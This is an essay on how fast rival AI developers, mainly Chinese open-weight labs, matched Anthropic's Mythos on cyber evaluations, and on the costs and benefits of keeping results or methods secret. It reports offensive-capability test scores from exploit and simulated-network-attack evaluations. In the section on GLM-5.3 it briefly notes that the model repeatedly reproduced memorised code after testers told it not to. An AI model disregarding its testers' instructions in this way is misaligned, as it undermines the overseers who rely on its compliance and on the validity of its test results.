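The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Headlines soon said it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. SecureWorld's *Alert* traces the most widely shared comparison to a test by the security company Semgrep on a single type of flaw. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 per cent, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code scored between 32 and 37. That result does not show how GLM-5.2 compared with Mythos, although Z.ai claimed that the model matched Mythos on other bug-finding tests.

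AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months comes from broader tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that normally require a decade of experience. AISI then looked for an older closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro like Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

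The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It had 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking, so its lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline range.

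AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. The simulations also had no defenders trying to stop the attacker. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A more important caveat for Wiener's claim is that both Chinese models had matched models that Anthropic released before Mythos. The lag of four to seven months therefore doesn't measure how long it takes to match Mythos itself, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump to Mythos.

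In a second test in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared a Chinese model directly with the newer American ones. The model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July. The table combines figures from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

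| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress towards a complete exploit | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 known browser flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. So a hundred days after the announcement, the best Chinese open-weight model could occasionally carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network, but had not built a complete exploit for any of the browser flaws. The two institutes called their results preliminary, partly because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3.

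### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai used the time to test it with vetted security partners. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Mythos, but Z.ai did so only briefly and then let anyone download its model.

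Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On the browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance.

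Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its warning about open-weight models may help its case for keeping its own models closed. But it had no commercial reason to exaggerate how close a cheap Chinese model had come to its own, so the scores are fairly credible. The scores do not show that Z.ai had caught up with the best American models. In July those models had built complete exploits for about half of the same browser flaws, far more than the 14 per cent Mythos Preview managed in Anthropic's test. The two tests may have used different models and limits, so we can't compare the percentages directly.

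Later evaluations disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 was. CAISI's parent agency estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index and finds that GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A four-month lag, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the American models of April, when Mythos appeared, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with those of January or February. In the second case, it would not yet have matched Mythos.

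GLM-5.3 did worse on whole attacks. The security company Irregular reported in October that the model had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other openly available model Irregular had tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the attacks were not identical.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. This is a reason for caution about tests on known flaws, because a model that remembers published code may also remember how programmers later fixed it, and so could seem to discover a flaw that it had only recognised.

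### Z.ai's forecast

In June, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said Tang might be wrong by a few months at most.

By mid-November 2026 the forecast of parity had partly come true. GLM-5.3 was building exploits about as often as Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test by September, but nobody had shown parity in completing whole attacks reliably.

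Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to Mythos when Moonshot released its weights on 5 November. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that it scored 81 on Moonshot's own cybersecurity benchmark, where Kimi K3 had scored 33. On another important benchmark it was only three percentage points below Mythos 5, the slightly stronger model that Anthropic released in June. Both scores are Moonshot's claims. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model, but that ranking excludes closed models such as Mythos, and Colville mentions no result for a whole attack.

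Outsiders may soon find it harder to tell how close Chinese developers are to matching Mythos. In October China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had kept the weights of its newest flagship private. A Chinese company could therefore match Mythos without releasing anything that outsiders could test.

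### Would they have caught up anyway?

Zhou's speech and Chen's warning show that Mythos made some influential people in China want a similar model more, but not that Chinese models improved faster as a result. Models had already been getting better at hacking for years. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

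Followers' lag seems to have shrunk before the announcement, whereas it should have shrunk after April if the announcement had helped them catch up. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, trailed by only five months on the short tasks, and DeepSeek must have done nearly all the work on it before hearing about Mythos. GLM-5.3's lag, about four months by one estimate and six to seven by another, is not clearly shorter than the four to seven months AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. This comparison is rough, because the estimates come from different tests. The announcement could also have helped followers without shrinking their lag, since the leaders were improving quickly and followers had to do the same just to keep pace.

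The date a follower would have matched Mythos without help from the announcement depends on whether we count the usual lag from April or from November 2026, when Epoch AI's earlier trend would have reached Mythos's level.

| Lag counted from | Match expected with a lag of 4 to 7 months | Match expected with a lag of 6 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's announcement, April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
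| The date on the earlier trend, November 2026 | March to June 2027 | May to September 2027 |

GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, the earliest date in the table. By Barry's broader measure, it had not caught up with Mythos Preview by then, so there was no early arrival to explain. It did equal Mythos Preview on one exploit test. Based on that test and the November starting point, someone could argue that Z.ai was at least seven months early and that the demonstration might be the reason.

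Z.ai's account doesn't suggest that it learned much from Anthropic. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. DeepSeek had published a recipe for reinforcement learning in January 2025. Mythos may have led Z.ai to spend more on this training or to aim it at security, and Tang's forecast shows that the company was comparing itself with Mythos by June. We can't tell whether Z.ai changed its plans, because we don't know what they were before April.

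Distillation is another possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable, another Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests this would explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so there would have been few answers to those requests to copy. The scores fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had given hacking little attention. A Chinese developer might also have got access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's partners, though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

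Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer may not need to aim for these skills. The company removed dangerous cyber material from the training data, and says this lowered the model's cybersecurity ability by 9.5 percentage points. Its score still rose from 33 to 81, which Moonshot attributed to better general programming data. If that is right, a company that wanted only a better programming assistant could have come close to Mythos without having heard of it. It could have done so partly by distilling ordinary programming answers, which Anthropic would have had no reason to filter out.

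## What AI developers can gain by keeping results or methods secret

Z.ai and Moonshot came close to Mythos on some tests within seven months, although Anthropic had told them almost nothing about how it made the model. Cases like this tempt people to conclude that a developer gains nothing by keeping its methods secret. Applied to AI, Wiener's argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. A developer cannot hide a result once it uses it.
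2. The result is most of what a rival needs.
3. Hiding the method is therefore futile.

The premise that results are hard to hide fits bombs and products on sale, but it fits AI less well, because a company can use a model privately to write software or do research. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, and nobody outside could have detected it the way the Americans detected the first Soviet bomb test. The premise that rivals need only know a result is possible is true of only some rivals. A company short of chips needs much more than that knowledge, and so does one that never doubted the result was possible.

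Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a rival would need twelve months to match a new model if it knew neither the result nor the method. Seeing the result would cut that to seven months, and learning the method as well would cut it to four. The result is the larger secret, because knowing it saves the rival five months. But a developer that has already announced the result can still delay its rival by three months by hiding the method.

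In the earlier table of a rival's gains, too, the method was worth another 20 to every rival that had seen the demonstration. A rival's earlier beliefs therefore determine how much a developer gives away by announcing a result, but not how much the developer then protects by hiding the method.

The value of a three-month lead depends on how people use it. If nobody does, the same things happen three months later. But a company can sell the best model for longer, and defenders can repair their software before attackers get a similar model, as Anthropic intended with Mythos. Epoch AI adds that leading companies can use their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, a lead of a few months could grow into a longer one.

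### Rivals who already expect the result

A demonstration is worth little to a rival that already expected the result. In the earlier example, a rival that starts at p = 0.9 gains about 56 on average without any help, 60 if it sees a demonstration and 78 if it learns only the method, so the method is worth about five times as much to it as the demonstration.

Many AI developers are probably close to this position because they trust the scaling laws. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes rapid progress as a predictable consequence of training with more and more compute. Several of the company's founders helped work out the scaling laws in 2019, and many of its staff have expected rapid progress ever since. People who already expect this progress do not need a competitor's announcement before they train a larger model.

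But the scaling laws did not show which abilities would come next. Anthropic also recalls that in 2019 logical reasoning, long-term memory and other things seemed like possible "walls" that would slow or stop progress. So even someone who trusted the scaling laws could have learned a good deal from seeing a model reason well.

Mathematics is a recent example. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had resolved, or made substantial progress on, problems that had been open for decades. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in mathematics. About a month after OpenAI's announcement, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians had used an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*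 (2026).

OpenAI's announcements may have shown its rivals how quickly a language model could improve at research mathematics, though they evidently did not need the announcements to learn that such models could do it at all. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the progress of its newest model surprised even the company's own mathematicians.

### What the open-weight lag can show

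The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models is the closest thing to a regular measure of how far followers trail. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind before late 2025 and about four months behind in 2026. One could read the four months as the lead that developers gain by keeping methods secret, and the extra month as the gain from growing secrecy.

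That reading would be a mistake, because the two groups of developers differ in both compute and knowledge. Epoch AI called the lag roughly constant in its April essay. Distillation probably shortens the lag, and American limits on chip exports to China probably lengthen it.

The lag also depends on which companies choose to release their weights. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 was released, while Alibaba had shown signs of moving towards closed models. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model, the lag would fall to zero even if the company kept its training method secret.

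There is also no comparison group, because all the followers had seen the leaders' results and could read the methods that DeepSeek and others had published. To isolate the effect of keeping methods secret, we would need two groups of developers with similar staff and chips, only one of which knew how the leaders trained their models.

The figure does suggest that secret methods weren't holding back the best open-weight developers by much more than four months, on average. Even if the leaders had published all their methods, open-weight developers with far less compute would probably not have overtaken them. This rough limit applies only to the time between public releases.

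### Four policies

A developer does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | What rivals do not get | Delay it could buy | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results, hide methods | Method, and sometimes direction | Weeks to a few months against capable rivals | Outsiders cannot check how the developer got its results |
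| Delay announcing results | Feasibility and direction, for a time | At most the length of the delay; little or nothing against rivals already at work | Lost sales and publicity; defenders get less warning |
| Hide both | Feasibility, direction and method | As long as the secret lasts, against rivals that would have responded | Fewer recruits, donors and outside critics; no public warning |
| Tell only governments and auditors | The same as hiding both, unless someone leaks | Slightly less than hiding both | More people who might leak; few people to check the work |

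The delays are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them. The best evidence for the policy of hiding only methods is still that DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1, while Alibaba took 44 days to match R1. DeepSeek's published recipe explains only part of that gap of nearly three months.

### OpenAI's mathematics: published results, hidden methods

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 8 September it announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI said that by 21 September the model had also resolved more than a hundred other open problems. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model, but it still had not released the model itself.

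OpenAI disclosed some information about how it had produced the manuscripts. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute used and statistics on the problems attempted. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper began with a single prompt to a single AI agent.

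A rival could infer that it does not need an elaborate team of cooperating models or an enormous budget for each problem, which would help it decide which approach to pursue. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result only eleven days after training began, so it probably started from a strong existing model, though that is a guess. A rival could also train on the proofs, especially those a computer has checked. But OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model, which is what a rival would most want to copy.

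OpenAI has released several results in this way. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It attributed the result to general advances in reinforcement learning and to a lot of computing while the model worked on each problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI did not disclose the model's design, its training data or the cost per problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from Astra in August 2026, before Astra's release.

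Because OpenAI published its proofs, outsiders could quickly find mistakes in them:

- In February 2026 it published attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Experts then found that one proof it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.
- After the August results, mathematicians traced Astra's key step in one proof to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Scientific American reports that the result was less novel than it first appeared.
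- On 7 October, the day after the large release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

If OpenAI had kept these proofs secret, its rivals would have had less to learn from, but OpenAI might have gone on believing the ones that were wrong.

Hiding the method left other claims that outsiders could not check. Mathematicians can verify a proof without knowing how a model found it, but they cannot verify that the model found it alone. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, said it was still unclear whether mathematicians who used AI models had unwittingly supplied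 information that helped OpenAI's system reach the answer before them.

An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked companies to name the model and publish their prompts and the compute they used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed some of this advice but withheld the prompts and the compute for individual problems. The group also wrote on 29 September that it did not endorse companies testing closed models on difficult open problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report based on The New York Times.

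On 26 October OpenAI went further. It said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics, but it withheld the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Outside mathematicians therefore know that a proof may exist but have almost no idea how it works.

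This is close to the situation Wiener described. If someone now proved the theorem independently within a few months, that would be some of the better evidence for his claim. But the announcement is much less convincing than an explosion. Mathematicians also had a recent reason for caution, because a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had found that the computer-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought both the mismatch and the underlying solution could probably survive scrutiny, but a rival mathematician who hears only that OpenAI has a proof cannot make that judgement.

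### Anthropic's first Claude: a delayed result

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it was offering Claude to customers, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company also generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It said it also tried to be thoughtful about demonstrations, so it evidently accepted at least part of Wiener's argument.

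It is hard to say whether the delay slowed anyone down. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was available to the public. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter's best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude.

If that is right, Anthropic hid Claude from the public but not from the competitor most likely to respond. But the commenter was only about 30 per cent confident and gave no direct evidence. Another person replied that OpenAI might have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic had shown restraint. Anthropic may also have given up a great deal of investment and publicity that an earlier release could have brought.

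Rumours are often less convincing than public demonstrations, but they can reach the few people whose decisions matter. If a rival's chief scientist hears from one trusted colleague that Claude works, that may be enough to raise p above the threshold for starting a project, even if newspapers remain unconvinced.

Rivals can also learn from silence, as Flerov did when he inferred secret bomb projects from the absence of papers on fission. An AI company that regularly publishes on a technique and suddenly stops may draw attention to that technique. Rivals learn less from the silence if the company never publishes on such subjects, or if it withholds failures as well as successes. As with the meaningless messages in Wiener's codebreaking example, either policy works only if the company adopts it before it has anything to hide.

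### MIRI and Conjecture: secrecy by default

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adopted a policy of keeping most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* explains that MIRI would usually release results only when it expected a specific benefit for safety.

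MIRI was trying to find clearer concepts for thinking about AI systems and their goals, but it could not predict whether these would also help people build more powerful AI. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds and makes computer arithmetic more reliable but no faster. Ideas like that would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which people developed long before they used it to build machine-learning systems. MIRI thought it might take years to tell the two kinds apart.

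MIRI also expected secrecy to help its own researchers and speed up its research overall. Some of them had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share what they discussed. These reports are weak evidence that secrecy speeds up research, because people may think well at a retreat for other reasons, such as enjoying it.

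MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and assess recruits, raise money and get useful criticism from outsiders. It called these drawbacks substantial and thought it would face most of them in full. It also acknowledged that the longer it held a finding back, the more likely others were to waste time rediscovering it. Wiener had complained of the same waste in wartime research.

Two years later MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had kept private. We can't tell whether more outside criticism would have helped, since the problems were very hard and outsiders had seen little of the work.

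MIRI disclosed some details of its research, including that it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting a model during training) and that it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. Rivals could therefore learn the general direction of the work, but they had little reason to follow it because MIRI had no impressive result to demonstrate.

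Conjecture, a London AI company, wrote stricter rules. Two of its founders had helped to lead EleutherAI, so they knew from experience how much an open project could spread. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) divides the company's projects into three levels:

- Only people on a written list may know about a *secret* project.
- Named groups, such as the whole company or another safety organisation, may know about a *private* one.
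- Anyone may know about a *public* one.

Conjecture's policy covers code and new techniques that make training faster. It also forbids employees from revealing that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a technique that somebody else has published. The technique is already public, so Conjecture is hiding only its opinion that the technique is worth trying. A rival choosing among hundreds of published techniques might find that opinion valuable.

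Employees may not reveal how many secret projects exist, but if asked directly, they should admit that a policy prevents them from answering. This makes a refusal less informative, because employees give the same answer whether the secret is important or trivial.

Conjecture also explained why it did not share secrets with all its staff. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is about 74 per cent (0.99^30). If each has a 95 per cent chance, it falls to 21 per cent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which is not quite true because colleagues influence one another. But it shows why a company with thousands of employees should not expect to keep a widely shared secret for long.

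A company that stops its researchers from talking to each other may slow itself down more than it slows its rivals. Conjecture wrote that sharing information makes people more effective and that nearly all ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions.

### Why hide a result at all?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general argument for withholding some true information in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb, from idea hazards, such as the general idea of using fission to make a bomb. He noted that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make others more likely to succeed in building one.

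Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which people may overlook a dangerous fact among the thousands available to them until someone points out that it is important. A company that announces that an AI model is good at hacking may draw this use to the attention of criminals who already use similar models for other purposes. Conjecture's rule about published techniques deals with the same problem.

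In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom was more favourable to openness, which he thought would mostly benefit society in the short and medium term because more people could use the technology. He worried mainly about a later race to build extremely powerful AI. A developer with a long lead can stop to make its system safer without being overtaken, but one with a lead of a few weeks may feel unable to stop. If publishing results and methods shortens the lead, it also reduces the time for safety work. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals more than openness about everything.

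Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a related conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their mathematical model, competing teams choose how many precautions to skip in order to finish sooner, and the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. This is a reason to hide results even from rivals that already know the method. But the model is very simple, and its teams cannot negotiate, submit to regulation or decide that the prize is not worth the risk.

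The case for hiding a result also depends on whether people could act on the warning that disclosure would give them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers should be wary of copying the disclosure habits of computer security. A software company can often fix a reported flaw with an update, but society has no comparable fix for convincing fake text. By this standard, Anthropic had a better reason to tell software companies about Mythos than it would have had to advertise a model that was good at deceiving people.

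### The price of hiding results

Defenders cannot prepare for an ability they do not know about. If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos, rivals might have had slightly less reason to catch up, but many of them were already improving quickly. The organisations in Project Glasswing would have lost several months to prepare and gained little or no extra protection from the secrecy.

Governments also need to know what companies can already do. In the second half of 2022, officials who judged the state of AI by the models on sale would have known nothing about Claude. This did little obvious harm, but it would be more serious if a company secretly had a model that could automate much of the company's research, because the company might then gain further abilities before outsiders knew about the first ones. Its managers would decide alone how much risk to take, and they would have a financial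 reason to be optimistic.

Anthropic's plans illustrate the conflict. It wanted to avoid demonstrations that would encourage a race, but it also said that if AI turned out to be very dangerous, its role would be to provide evidence and warn others. It could hardly persuade them that a dangerous ability existed while hiding all evidence of it.

Secrecy is also bad for business. Customers will not pay for a model they have never heard of, and many researchers want public credit for their work. A company that gives up too much revenue will have less to spend on chips and may lose the lead it was trying to protect.

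### Telling only governments and auditors

A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by telling officials and independent auditors about a result before, or instead of, telling the public. Several laws now require limited disclosure of this kind.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, which the public does not get, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company can therefore keep a model off the market without announcing it, but it can't lawfully hide its assessments of catastrophic risk from the state.

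New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet its test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations meet this test. Most of a developer's other duties under the Act begin only when it puts the model on the European market.

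These laws require developers to disclose much more about their results than about their methods. California allows companies to remove trade secrets from what they publish. The European Union requires companies to publish a summary of their training data and give officials confidential technical documents, but it does not make them publish their training code or recipes. A developer can obey all three laws and still withhold from rivals most of what they would need to copy its work.

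Auditors can also check claims the public cannot. An auditor who sees the prompts, the training data and the failed attempts behind OpenAI's proofs could judge whether the model had worked alone. But a small group may miss mistakes that thousands of mathematicians would find, and a company may choose auditors it expects to be friendly.

Each additional official or auditor who learns a secret might leak it. By Conjecture's calculation, if a company tells 100 of them and each is 99 per cent reliable, the secret has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. A leak would probably do less damage if those people knew only what the model could do and how dangerous it was. Governments can prepare for a new ability without knowing how to train the model, so a developer has little reason to tell most officials and auditors the method.
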